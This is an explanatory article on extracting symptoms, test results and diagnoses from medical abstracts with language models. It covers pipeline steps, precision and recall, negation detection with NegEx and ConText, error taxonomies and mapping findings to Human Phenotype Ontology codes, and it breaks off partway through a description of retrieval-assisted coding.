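# Extracting symptoms, test results and diagnoses from medical abstracts with language models: errors, assessment and reliability

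## The task and the people who rely on it

Information extraction converts prose into structured records that a computer can search and count. In medicine the prose is often an abstract, the summary of a few hundred words at the start of a research paper, and the records list the symptoms, test results and diagnoses it reports. Specialists did this by hand for decades, and many still do. Since about 2022, researchers have also used large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which take a written instruction (a prompt) and return text.

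Abstracts are a natural starting point because anyone can download them, while publishers' licences restrict access to many full papers. There are far too many abstracts for people to read. PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical papers, listed more than 36 million articles by March 2024 and gains about 5,000 a day, according to *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

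### One patient or a group

Some abstracts summarise case reports, which describe the presentation, diagnosis, treatment and outcome of one patient, usually because the case was unusual. Oancea and Mirică (2025), in *Adult Pleomorphic Rhabdomyosarcoma*, report on a 63-year-old man with a bleeding tumour on the back of his chest wall, a rare soft-tissue cancer. He had previously had thyroid cancer. Surgeons removed the new tumour, but it came back and spread to his lungs, bones and lymph nodes. Because all these details belong to one man, a record can list them together. But some statements in a case report are not about the patient. This abstract opens by saying that rhabdomyosarcoma is mostly a disease of children, a general fact about the disease that does not describe him.

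An abstract about a trial or a cohort (a group of patients studied together) usually gives counts for the group instead of details about each patient. Danis, Bamshad and colleagues (2024), in *A corpus of GA4GH phenopackets*, give the example of a paper in which 7 of 12 patients have scoliosis, a curved spine, and 3 of 12 have flat feet. Readers can't tell from these counts which patients have which conditions, and anywhere from zero to three patients could have both. Danis and colleagues therefore left such papers out of Phenopacket Store, their collection of 6,668 one-patient records.

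A description of a disease needs the same fractions. The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary of abnormal features, comes with a file linking diseases to their features, and *Revisiting Minamata disease through computational phenotypic similarity analysis* counts 198,099 links in it that include a frequency. A symptom reported in a cohort abstract likewise applies to a percentage of the group. If 7 out of 12 patients have scoliosis and a system records only "scoliosis: present", the record omits how common the symptom was and doesn't describe any particular patient.

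### From search to stored record

In *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction*, Reichenpfader, Appiagyei and colleagues (2026) ran the whole process on abstracts about sarcomas, which are cancers of bone and soft tissue. They used gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to download.

The process starts with a search. Their search combined sarcoma terms with PubMed's "case reports" label and returned 58,265 records, of which only 42,018 had an abstract. A search can miss relevant papers before a model is used, and people who rely on the results are unlikely to notice. In *PrionNER*, Dao, Ly and colleagues (2026) collected abstracts on prion diseases, which are fatal brain disorders such as Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. They excluded terms like "mouse", "cell" and "protein" to keep out laboratory studies. This filter, though sensible, may well have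 removed some clinical abstracts too, because doctors who suspect Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease have long tested spinal fluid for a protein called 14-3-3.

PubMed applies its label loosely, so the sarcoma team next had the model classify every abstract and keep only those about a single human patient. That left 24,588 abstracts, a little over two fifths of the search results.

The system then looks for clinical entities such as symptoms, signs, test results and diagnoses. One design marks every mention. Dao and colleagues' annotators did this by hand for 31 kinds of entity and found 6,955 mentions in 317 abstracts, about 22 per abstract. The other design uses a schema, a fixed list of questions with permitted forms of answer. Reichenpfader and colleagues asked 53 questions about every abstract, each in a separate request, for a total of about 1.3 million requests. A schema makes the answers easy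 to tabulate, but it misses any symptom that no question covers.

"Fever" and "no fever" name the same entity, so to record a finding the system must also determine the entity's assertion status, meaning whether the text states it as present, absent, suspected or belonging to someone else. The next step is normalisation, which matches the text's words to an entry in a standard vocabulary so that "flat feet" and "pes planus" count as one thing. The sarcoma pipeline did not do this. It used lists of labels that the model had compiled from the abstracts, and "Surgery" and "Surgical Excision" remained separate answers about treatment, so counting only "Surgery" would undercount operations.

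Finally, the system stores the record with a pointer to its source. The sarcoma pipeline also required an evidence span, a passage from the abstract, for every non-empty answer, and software checked that the passage occurred there. If an answer failed the checks, the model had up to three attempts before the pipeline logged the item as a failure. Where the abstract did not mention something, the pipeline stored "unknown" or an empty list. Failed extractions and missing information are worth keeping apart, but the difference is easy to lose. In the study's summary statistics, an empty field could mean either.

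Errors accumulate along such a chain. Hirschman, Yeh and colleagues (2005), in *Overview of BioCreAtIvE*, describe an early test in which systems had to find evidence in full papers for what a given protein does. The systems got about 30% right, which is roughly the result of three steps at 70% accuracy each (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). By the same arithmetic, five steps at 95% leave 77% of records free of errors if the errors are independent. The errors may not be independent when a language model does several steps in one request.

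### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose an abstract contains 20 findings. A system extracts 18, and 16 of those are correct.

- Precision is the share of extracted findings that are correct: 16 / 18 = 0.89.
- Recall is the share of findings in the text that the system extracts correctly: 16 / 20 = 0.80.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.89 × 0.80 / (0.89 + 0.80) = 0.84.

F1 is convenient for ranking systems, but it doesn't show whether a system tends to miss findings or extract wrong ones. If the first two numbers were swapped, so that the text held 18 findings and the system extracted 20, F1 would still be 0.84. Precision would be 0.80 and recall 0.89, so this second system would miss a smaller share of the findings but get more of its output wrong.

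The same measures apply to the selection step. Dao and colleagues used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, to pick out relevant prion abstracts, and people checked 1,383 of its decisions. Among these, the model had accepted 868 abstracts, 755 of them correctly, and had rejected 17 that it should have kept. That makes precision 0.87 and recall 0.98. The team was content with this balance because, for a rare disease, missing a relevant abstract is worse than reading an irrelevant one. The true recall may be lower, since people checked only 515 of the 1,834 abstracts that the model had rejected, and there may be more relevant ones among the rest.

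### From dictionaries to prompts

The first systems looked words up in a dictionary. MetaMap, a program in use at the National Library of Medicine since 1994, splits a sentence into phrases, generates variants of each word, finds matching entries in a very large medical vocabulary and scores them from 0 to 1,000. For "obstructive sleep apnea" it finds 11 candidate entries, one with a perfect score. In *An overview of MetaMap*, Aronson and Lang (2010) wrote that ambiguity was perhaps its greatest weakness. Chen and colleagues give the typical example of "AP2", which can mean a gene, a chemical or a cell line. A program can't determine which is meant from a dictionary alone. Hand-written rules were still common for a long time. *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care*, a review of work from before generative AI spread, covered 226 studies on cancer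 patients' notes, and 112 of them used such rules.

Trained taggers instead learn to mark names from a few thousand sentences that people have already marked. For years each research group tested its tagger on its own data, so nobody could compare the results. BioCreative, whose first workshop took place in 2004, gave every team the same training text and the same hidden test. Twenty-seven groups took part, and four teams scored above 0.80 F1 at finding gene and protein names in sentences from abstracts. *A knowledge-poor approach to chemical-disease relation extraction* describes a later task, in BioCreative V, where teams had to find disease names in PubMed abstracts and supply a standard code for each. Later taggers built on BERT, a language model from Google that learns general patterns from unmarked text before being trained on marked examples.

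Prompting is convenient because it needs few or no marked examples, but so far it has been less accurate at tagging than training a model. Agrawal, Hegselmann and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Clinical Information Extractors*, showed that general models of the GPT-3 family could extract information from patients' notes with a handful of examples or none. On disease names in PubMed abstracts, Chen and colleagues got an F1 of at most 0.64 from prompted GPT-4, a 2023 model, against 0.91 for a trained tagger. Newer models also trailed in Dao and colleagues' 2026 test on prion abstracts, which counted only exact matches. Trained taggers reached about 0.82, Google's Gemma-4-31B 0.71 and GPT-5.4 0.65. Large models do overtake the older taggers once they are trained on the task. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) reports a best F1 of 0.34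 for prompted open-weight models on Japanese case reports, and 0.88 to 0.91 for all but the smallest after training, compared with 0.84 for taggers built on BERT.

### Who uses the records

A curator is a specialist who enters facts from the literature in a database and checks them. For rare diseases, this means turning published cases into records one by one, and the backlog is large. For *A systematic analysis of mitochondrial aminoacyl tRNA synthetase variants*, researchers read 87 papers by hand and collected 957 features connected with ten genes, while the standard download from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) held 336. Reference sources also disagree. In *A custom phenotypic profile for Fanconi anemia*, Connelly, Laraway and colleagues (2026) found that two of the main sources, OMIM and Orphanet, together list 285 features of this inherited marrow disorder but share only 36. They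 used a language model to fill the gaps and corrected its output by hand. They worked from care guidelines, which are longer and more orderly than abstracts, but a curator would also treat a model's output from abstracts as a draft.

Systematic reviewers gather all the studies on one question and tabulate the findings. *Recurrence-Free Survival in Composite Hemangioendothelioma*, on a rare blood-vessel tumour, is a small example. The reviewers screened 256 titles and abstracts and rejected 177, so a misread abstract could exclude a patient whose full report they never opened. The 59 studies they kept gave them 105 patients, 53.3% of them female, so each patient accounts for almost one percentage point. Reviewers also need to know what a paper leaves out. In *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, Kim, Oh and Jeong (2026) entered "not reported" in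 their table of 83 studies wherever a value was missing, rather than inferring one.

Drug-safety teams watch for harm from medicines already on the market, partly by searching the literature for patients who fell ill while taking one. *Assessing the performance of large language models in literature screening for pharmacovigilance* calls doing this by hand "onerous and time-consuming". Kim and colleagues make an important distinction between adverse events and adverse reactions. An adverse event is any medical problem that follows the use of a medicine, whatever the cause. It becomes an adverse reaction only when there is reasonable suspicion that the medicine caused it. If an abstract mentions only a rash during treatment, the rash should be recorded as an adverse event. In Europe, companies must report adverse events to EudraVigilance, the EU's safety database, and a medically trained person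 assesses the data for warning signs, or signals, as *Quality of Reports on Drug Toxicity in Eudravigilance* explains. A confirmed signal can lead to regulatory action.

Of the people who rely on the extracted data, clinicians are the furthest from the original text. A geneticist with an undiagnosed child and several suspicious gene variants enters the child's features into software, which ranks the variants by how well those features match known links between genes and diseases. *AI-Guided Systems Neurogenomics in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* notes that an incomplete description of the patient weakens the ranking. Errors in the database should weaken it too. One such tool, from *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases*, uses more than 156,000 links between diseases and features, some of them from the medical literature. A wrong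 or missing link may lower the correct diagnosis in the ranking, and the clinician has no practical way to trace the drop to a sentence in an abstract.

### How one error spreads

That distance is the main reason to treat extraction as a safety matter. A doctor who doubts an abstract can reread it, but someone looking at a database field usually sees only the field, where a wrong value looks the same as a right one.

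Researchers also copy records into new studies. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* used 5,213 records from the Phenopacket Store collection to test diagnostic software. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* used 4,917 for a similar test in ten languages, and *GA4GH phenopacket-driven characterization of genotype-phenotype correlations in Mendelian disorders* used 8,207 for statistics on genes and symptoms. Experts made these records by hand and clinicians checked them, so they are much safer to use than raw model output, but machine-made records would spread in the same way. The three studies each used a different release of the collection, so correcting a record in the newest release does not correct results based on an older one. When a test uses a record's diagnosis as the correct answer,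 an error in that diagnosis also means that a program that diagnoses the patient correctly is marked wrong.

Copying can distort the totals even when each extraction is correct, because the same patient sometimes appears in several papers under different identifiers. Danis and colleagues warn curators about this. They also mention that the Monarch Initiative, which develops the HPO, was changing how it produces its disease descriptions so that they would draw on one-patient records of this kind. An error in one patient's record could then enter the disease description that the clinician's software searches.

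## What a correct extraction must record

A system can find every medical term in an abstract and still produce a false record. Here is an invented abstract:

> A 34-year-old woman had fever and swollen neck nodes but no joint pain. Her sister has lupus. Antinuclear antibodies were positive at 1:160. Lupus was suspected. A node biopsy showed Kikuchi disease.

Lupus is a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. Antinuclear antibodies are a blood marker that nearly everyone with lupus has, though some healthy people have it too. Kikuchi disease is an inflammation of the lymph nodes that usually clears up on its own and that doctors can mistake for lupus. A program that only listed terms would return fever, swollen neck nodes, joint pain, lupus, antinuclear antibodies and Kikuchi disease. All six are in the text, but a reader of the list would think the woman had joint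 pain and lupus.

### The parts of a finding

To prevent this, the system has to store each clinical entity together with what the authors wrote about it. A complete finding has seven parts: the type of entity, the person concerned, whether it is present or absent, how certain that is, when it occurred, any value with its unit, and a code from a standard vocabulary. This is the correct record of the invented abstract, with the name of each standard term in place of its code:

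| Entity | Type | Person | Present? | Certainty | Time | Value | Standard term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | Symptom | Patient | Present | Certain | This illness | None given | Fever |
| Swollen neck nodes | Sign | Patient | Present | Certain | This illness | None given | Cervical lymphadenopathy |
| Joint pain | Symptom | Patient | Absent | Certain | This illness | None | Arthralgia |
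| Lupus | Diagnosis | Sister | Present | Certain | Current | None | Systemic lupus erythematosus |
| Antinuclear antibodies | Test result | Patient | Present | Certain | This illness | 1:160 | Antinuclear antibody positivity |
| Lupus | Diagnosis | Patient | Present | Suspected | Before the biopsy | None | Systemic lupus erythematosus |
| Kikuchi disease | Diagnosis | Patient | Present | Certain | This illness | None | Kikuchi-Fujimoto disease |

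Some of these entries required judgment. It would be wrong to record the patient's lupus as absent, because nothing in the abstract shows that her doctors ruled it out. The biopsy explained her swollen nodes, but some patients have both diseases. The standard term for lupus is also debatable, because "systemic" is slightly more specific than the text, and one form of the disease affects only the skin.

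Many datasets combine person, presence and certainty into a single label. The 2010 i2b2 contest used six labels: present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical and "not associated with patient". *BRIDGE* (2025) reuses them to test language models. One label is enough for most sentences, but "her sister may have lupus" needs two because it is both uncertain and about someone else.

Leaving these parts out limits accuracy. If a share *f* of the findings in a text are not simply present, a system that records every finding as present can get at most 1 − *f* of them right. In the invented abstract, three of the seven findings (the joint pain and both mentions of lupus) are not simply present, so the maximum accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. Stinard (2026), in *ClinicalBench*, applies the same formula to each condition in hospital records and describes the maximum as well below 100% for conditions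 like pneumonia or diabetes. It may be higher for most abstracts, which have little room for negative findings.

### One error for each part

Each part can be wrong while the others are right, and a whole finding can be missing or made up.

| What is wrong | Wrong record | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Finding missing | No entry for antinuclear antibodies | Omission |
| Finding added | Rash: present | Unsupported finding |
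| Type | Antinuclear antibodies: diagnosis | Omission of a test result, plus an unsupported diagnosis |
| Person | The sister's lupus: patient | Wrong person |
| Presence | Joint pain: present | Reversed negation |
| Certainty | The patient's suspected lupus: certain | Suspicion recorded as diagnosis |
| Time | Kikuchi disease: past illness | Wrong time |
| Value | Antinuclear antibodies: 160 units/mL | Wrong value or unit |
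| Code | Fever: HP:0001954 | Wrong code |

The value 1:160 is a titre, the highest dilution of the blood sample at which the laboratory could still detect the antibodies. It has no unit, and adding a unit turns it into a different measurement. The wrong code, HP:0001954, swaps the last two digits of the HPO code for fever, HP:0001945. Checking that the code exists would not catch the mistake, because HP:0001954 is the code for recurrent fever.

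Two of these errors lead to the same false statement that the patient has lupus: attributing her sister's disease to her and treating a suspicion as a diagnosis. The stored record alone doesn't show which error occurred, so anyone trying to fix the system also needs the sentence it used.

### Published lists and the word "hallucination"

Researchers have drawn up similar lists, mostly from hospital records. *MedError* (2025) sorts 1,187 errors by four extraction programs (480 missed findings and 707 false ones) into 25 classes. Rasromani, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Interpretable Pancreatic Cystic Lesion Feature Extraction*, use nine kinds of error for reports on pancreas scans. Most of these have a counterpart above. Describing the wrong cyst, for instance, is much like describing the wrong person. They also count arithmetic mistakes, such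 as a wrong number of months between two scans, and contradictions within the report.

The lists differ most over what counts as "hallucination". Larsen, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction of Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) Concepts from Clinical Notes*, use the word for invented findings, a relative's condition given to the patient, reversed negations and diagnoses that the note doesn't support. They treat mapping errors separately, where the model read the finding correctly but gave it a wrong or non-existent code. Rasromani and colleagues use "hallucination" only for values that have no basis in the report. If a radiologist wrote that there were no nodules and the model recorded nodules, they call that a clinical reasoning error.

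*Longitudinal Language-Model Reasoning Enables Automated Labeling of Lung Cancer Recurrence* (2026) uses the term "hallucination" differently again. Among 134 false alarms in patients' records, its reviewers counted two hallucinations in which the model turned suspicious findings into a confirmed recurrence, and eight more in which it attached a real event to the wrong date. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as a claim unsupported by the input "or medical knowledge". This leaves unclear whether a statement that is true of lupus in general but missing from the text would count.

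A hallucination rate therefore means little without a definition of hallucination. Rasromani and colleagues found no hallucinations, but Larsen and colleagues would have counted any reversed negation in the same output as one. Reporting each kind of error under its own name is clearer, with "unsupported finding" kept for findings that have no basis in the text.

### How a rule detects negation

Negation has the longest history of study, partly because doctors write down so much that they did not find. The best-known method is NegEx, which Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001), in *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries*, designed for hospital notes. It works on one sentence at a time:

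1. Another program marks the medical terms in the sentence.
2. NegEx skips phrases that only look like negations, such as "gram negative" (a type of bacterium) or "not ruled out".
3. If a phrase such as "no", "denies" or "without" comes before a marked term, with at most five words between them, NegEx labels the term absent. A marked term counts as one word.
4. A few phrases, such as "unlikely", work backwards on a term that comes before them.
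5. All other terms stay "not absent".

In the invented abstract, "no" comes directly before "joint pain", so NegEx correctly marks joint pain as negated. Fever and the swollen nodes come before "no", so NegEx does not mark them as negated.

Chapman and colleagues tested NegEx on 1,000 sentences containing 1,235 findings, of which physicians judged 343 absent. NegEx caught 78% of the absent findings, and 84% of those it labelled absent were. An older rule, which negated everything from "no" to the end of the sentence, caught 88% of the absent findings, but only 68% of those it labelled absent were. Three simple phrases, "no", "without" and "no evidence of", accounted for 82% of NegEx's correct negations.

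The five-word window is a crude substitute for grammar and can be too narrow or too wide. If an abstract read "no joint pain, mouth ulcers, hair loss, chest pain, night sweats or rash", six words would separate "no" from "rash", counting each symptom as one, so NegEx would not mark the rash as absent. In "no cyanosis and positive edema", the window is too wide, and the rule wrongly marks the oedema (swelling from fluid) as absent. Word distance also can't distinguish "We did not detect an infection" from "We did not treat the infection", which have nearly the same structure, although the patient has an infection only in the second.

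NegEx also could not record doubt. It treated "versus" as a negation, which was wrong all 16 times the word came up. A doctor who writes "pneumonia versus bronchitis" is undecided between the two. The physicians who judged the test sentences labelled 164 of the findings ambiguous, but NegEx could only mark those as absent or not absent.

*ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007) later extended the window to the end of the sentence, but let words such as "but" close it early. It also added rules for whether a condition was recent or past, and whether it belonged to the patient or someone else. In 90 emergency reports, ConText found 97% of the negated conditions, but only 67% of those from the patient's past and four of the eight that belonged to someone else. ConText treats every condition as affirmed, recent and the patient's own unless a rule changes this, so when the rules miss a cue,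 it wrongly records the condition as the patient's current illness. *MultiCaRe-Thorax* (2026) describes a 50-character window that correctly handled 94 of 100 deliberately difficult sentences about chest scans. In the other six, a long clause left the negation outside the window.

The word "no" can introduce an abnormality, as in "no speech" in the description of a child. *CSI-OMIM* (2011), a search tool for summaries of genetic diseases, therefore treats "no" as a negation only before the name of a medical problem, as in "no dysarthria" (slurred speech). *CSI-OMIM* gives "no natal teeth" as an example that does not count as a negation. The rule is wrong here, because natal teeth are teeth present at birth, which is unusual, and the phrase describes a normal baby.

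### How language models handle negation, doubt and time

A language model can use the whole abstract rather than a fixed window, which should help with long lists and with sentences like the two about infection. Published results are mixed, though, and none of the following tests used research abstracts.

Kocaman, Gul and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Negation Detection*, gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, hospital notes in which people had already marked the medical problems, so it only had to give each one a label such as present or absent. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.94 for present and 0.89 for absent, while NegEx scored 0.90 for absent. GPT-4o scored lower on problems belonging to someone else (0.81) and on possible ones (0.69). The researchers work for a company that sells competing software, and they disguised the medical terms before sending the notes to GPT-4o, which may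 have lowered its scores. A much smaller model that they trained for the task scored 0.98 for absent and 0.76 for possible.

Negation may be harder to interpret in research prose than in hospital notes, because researchers often write about treatments that made no difference. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, a smaller 2024 model that was weak even for its time, on yes-or-no questions about narrative guideline text. The model answered 56.3% of all questions correctly, but only 31.6% of those where the right answer was "no". In one case the text stated that a treatment "provides no added benefit", and the model answered that it did help. Trial abstracts use similar language.

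Newer models seem better at the basic distinctions. Larsen and colleagues wrote four artificial clinic notes that included relatives' conditions and explicit negatives as traps. They ran five models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at least 50 times on each note. Hallucination rates stayed low even under a broad definition of hallucination, but four tidy notes are a small test. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information* (2026) reports that many errors in real notes from Japanese clinics came from lists followed by a single negation, such as "Diarrhea, nausea negative." Experts also disagree about whether that patient had diarrhoea. This problem should be rarer in abstracts, which are written in full sentences.

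Some of the difficulty with uncertainty comes from contradictory instructions. In their prompt, Rasromani and colleagues told the model to answer "yes" if a report described a cyst as "possibly" connected to the pancreatic duct. But according to their list of errors, the model should leave the field empty if the cyst "may communicate with the duct". Doctors also express doubt in many ways. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) lists 42 common hedging phrases, and the model that collected them sometimes mistook words about severity or onset for doubt. It is safer to store the original wording next to the category, so that someone can later decide whether "suggestive of" was strong enough to justify it.

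People and their tools can also mistake whose condition a note describes. Eight of Stinard's reference answers, drafted by software and partly corrected by a physician, listed a disease from the family history as the patient's own, so a model that read those notes correctly would have lost marks. *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes* (2026) reports weaker results on family history than on plainly worded conditions such as diabetes.

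The timing of events may be the hardest thing to record correctly. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, 2026), two Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 3.5, used heart patients' hospital records to answer questions. Accuracy was 96% on whether the patient had received a medicine or had a particular event, but 62% on when events happened. Only four questions were about timing, and the answers were often scattered across conflicting documents. An abstract is a single short text, so extracting from it mostly avoids that problem.

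Other timing errors can occur in any text. Wu and colleagues' expert reviewer found that models treated past conditions as current ones. This is an easy mistake with case reports because they use the past tense throughout, so "had" can refer to the present illness or an earlier one. *Leveraging Generative Large Language Models for Temporal Relation Extraction* (2026) tested Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, on French patient records. When people checked the time links it gave for rare-disease diagnoses, they judged 85% correct. Exact matching against the reference answers had accepted only 53%, partly because it rejected dates in a different format. For symptoms and other features, people accepted 71%.

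### Stated and inferred findings

If an abstract gives a haemoglobin of 7 g/dL but never mentions anaemia, the record should keep the value as a stated finding and add anaemia as an inferred one, with the cut-off used to infer it. The inference is medically safe because the World Health Organization's cut-offs, which depend on age, sex and pregnancy, are all well above 7 g/dL.

A haemoglobin of 12.5 g/dL indicates anaemia in a man but not in a woman, so the system also needs the patient's sex. Even a value of 7 is unclear if the abstract omits the unit, because some European laboratories report haemoglobin in mmol/L. A value of 7 mmol/L is about 11.3 g/dL, which in most adults is mild anaemia at worst.

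It makes sense to let the system apply a definition but not make a diagnosis. "Afebrile" means having no fever, so the absence of fever counts as stated. The software around ConText inferred from "pulse rate 75" that the patient did not have a fast heartbeat, which is as safe as the inference in the anaemia example. But a heart murmur has many causes. Larsen and colleagues count it as a hallucination when a model records a specific heart defect on the basis of a murmur, without a scan to confirm it. By the same reasoning, positive antinuclear antibodies do not justify recording lupus.

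Whoever designs the schema has to decide in advance whether the model may infer findings that the text does not state, and instructions often conflict on this. Rasromani and colleagues told their model to extract only what the report explicitly mentioned, but also to record a widened pancreatic duct whenever the diameter exceeded 4 mm. In *Multicriteria Optimization of Language Models for Heart Failure With Preserved Ejection Fraction* (2025), which used Spanish health records, the annotator inferred a symptom from an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, although the written criteria did not allow it. Three models followed the criteria and were marked wrong.

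Models are also much less reliable at inferring features than at extracting stated ones. With a tool for looking up HPO terms, the models in Larsen and colleagues' test averaged an F1 of 0.76 on stated features and 0.34 on inferred ones. If a database mixed the two without labelling them, its users wouldn't know which entries were less reliable.

### Absent, not mentioned or failed

The invented abstract states that the woman had no joint pain and doesn't mention a rash. If the software had crashed halfway through, it might have returned nothing about either. A database needs a separate value for each of these three situations: "absent", "not mentioned" and "extraction failed".

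Merging "absent", "not mentioned" and "extraction failed" distorts any count. In a hypothetical set of 100 case-report abstracts on one disease, 30 describe a rash, 10 state that there was none, 55 don't mention it, and extraction fails on 5. If the database stores the other 70 as "no", the disease appears to cause a rash in 30% of patients. Counting only the 40 abstracts with a clear answer gives 75%, which is probably too high, since authors are more likely to mention a rash when the patient has one. From these abstracts alone, the true figure for the 100 patients could be anywhere from 30% to 90%.

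Some designs deliberately merge "absent" and "not mentioned". Rasromani and colleagues prompted their model to record a thickened cyst wall as "false" if the report did not mention it. That is a reasonable guess for a scan report, because a radiologist who examines a cyst would normally note such a warning sign, but a poor one for an abstract, which has room for only a few of the patient's features. OMOP, a common format for sharing hospital data, also loses the distinction. Stinard points out that its table of conditions excludes negated ones, so a patient whose doctors ruled out lupus looks the same there as one who was never tested for it.

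Failed extractions need their own value in the record so that someone can identify them and run them again. The sarcoma project's summary statistics did not show which extractions had failed.

An extraction should also record when the model is uncertain, but models rarely report uncertainty. Matheson and colleagues instructed their model to decline any question it could not answer confidently. It declined 43 of 4,214 questions (about 1%) and answered 9% incorrectly.

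## Matching findings to standard medical codes

Databases store findings as codes because authors word the same finding in different ways. A code also stays the same when someone translates the record or when the vocabulary's editors change the finding's preferred name.

Different users need different vocabularies. PubMed's indexers use Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), drug regulators use MedDRA, and rare-disease databases mostly use the HPO. The HPO's June 2026 release has 19,836 concepts and 44,814 names and synonyms for them, according to *OntologyAligner* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

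### How the HPO is organised

The HPO is a hierarchy that runs from broad concepts to specific ones, where each link means "is a kind of". For example, missing arms and missing legs are both abnormalities of the limb (Murphy, Schilder and Skene, 2026, *Using GPT-4 to annotate the severity of all phenotypic abnormalities*). Insomnia is a kind of sleep disturbance, so a search for sleep disturbance should also return every patient coded for insomnia, but a search for insomnia won't return patients coded only for sleep disturbance.

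The numbers in the codes are arbitrary. Seizure is HP:0001250, ataxia (poor coordination) is HP:0001251 and hypotonia (low muscle tone) is HP:0001252, so one wrong digit can record a different symptom. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) contrasts these codes with gene symbols such as BRCA1, which resembles the name it stands for ("breast cancer 1"). A model can use that resemblance to match the symbol to the name.

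The vocabulary also changes. In one widely used test set from 2019, annotators coded "thin corpus callosum" (a thin bridge between the halves of the brain) as an underdeveloped corpus callosum, but the HPO now has a separate code for a thin one. Tao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoPCR*, found five such mentions, and a system that used the newer code would be marked wrong on all of them. A record should therefore include the HPO release as well as the code.

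Some findings have no code. *Refining Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) to enable better phenotype-genotype integration* (2026) examined 111 patients with autoimmune rheumatic diseases and found five features missing from the HPO, including autoimmune hepatitis and tenosynovitis (inflammation around a tendon). A system that must always return a code will return a wrong one for these features, so systems need the option to return "no suitable code" and keep the original words.

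### Why models give wrong codes

A language model without access to the vocabulary has to produce codes from what it retained from its training text. In *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) gave two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, the names of all 18,988 HPO terms and asked for their codes. GPT-4o got 8.8% right and Llama got 9.3%.

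The likely reason is that authors write the names of symptoms and rarely the codes. In PubMed Central, a free archive of full papers, the average HPO term appeared about 30,900 times and the average code about once. The best predictor of a correct answer was how often a term and its code had been used, while the term's length and depth in the hierarchy made little difference. About 40% of the terms had never been used to describe a disease in the HPO's own files. Only 0.3% of the answers for those terms were right and, by subtraction, only about 15% for the rest.

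This test counts an obscure term as heavily as a common one, so the models score lower on it than they would on real text. The same research group had earlier tested GPT-4o on 1,820 symptoms from summaries of neurological diseases, and it got 62.3% right without help (Hier, Do and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2024, *A Simplified Retriever to Improve Accuracy of Phenotype Normalizations*). They also noticed that when a model was wrong, it had usually named the right HPO term, or nearly the right one, but attached the wrong code. A simple fix might therefore be to ignore the model's code and look up the name it gave.

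### An early test on abstracts

In *An evaluation of GPT models for phenotype concept recognition*, Groza, Caufield and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on both finding the features and coding them. Both models are now long out of date, but researchers still use the 228 PubMed abstracts from the test. The reference standard (the experts' answers) for these abstracts contains 2,773 mentions of HPO terms. A second set held 454 short observations from physical examinations, such as "Small umbilical hernia. Mild distention."

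GPT-4 was tested with seven prompts. With plain instructions, it reached a macro F1 of at most 0.37 on the abstracts and 0.47 on the observations. Macro F1 here counts each code once per document, however often the feature comes up. The seventh prompt also included a list of terms with their codes, and with it GPT-4 reached 0.58 on the abstracts and 0.75 on the observations.

Those two scores are the study's best-known results, but they overstate how well the model would do on a new abstract. The model was given a list of exactly the terms in the reference standard, which nobody would have for a new abstract, so it never had to choose among the thousands of other HPO terms. When the researchers replaced the list with 1,165 terms drawn at random from similar parts of the HPO, the scores fell to 0.40 and 0.48, partly because most of the right answers were no longer on the list. The comparison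 with older tools also depends on the measure. When every mention was counted, GPT-4 with the original list scored 0.43 on the abstracts, against 0.62 for PhenoTagger, a trained tagger from 2021.

The researchers then ran GPT-4 five times with the same plain prompt and the same texts. Precision and recall barely changed between runs, but the codes it returned varied. Only 76% of the correct codes appeared in all five runs, compared with 28% of the wrong ones. Two databases built this way would therefore have similar measured accuracy but different contents. Because wrong codes recur less often than correct ones, keeping only the codes that appear in every run should raise precision, but it would also omit more correct codes.

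That filter would not catch a mistake the model makes every time. GPT-4 consistently coded "Angelman's syndrome", a genetic disorder of development, as HP:0001058, which means poor wound healing. It should have assigned no code, because the HPO lists features and Angelman's syndrome is a disease. Checking that the code exists would not help either, because HP:0001058 is a real code. Nonexistent codes made up at most about 1% of the output, but Larsen and colleagues report that newer models working from memory often produced them, so the check is still worth having.

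### Looking up candidates before answering

Instead of relying on memory, a system can search the vocabulary first and show the model a short list. The 2024 study by Hier and colleagues used a simple version:

1. A program converts each of 30,234 HPO names and synonyms into a vector, a long list of numbers. Phrases with similar meanings should get similar vectors.
2. The program converts the phrase from the text in the same way.
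3. It compares the phrase's vector **a** with each stored vector **b** by their cosine similarity, **a·b** / (|**a**| |**b**|), which equals 1 when the two point in the same direction.
4. It adds the 20 closest terms and their codes to the prompt.
5. The language model picks the best match and copies its code, or answers that none fits.

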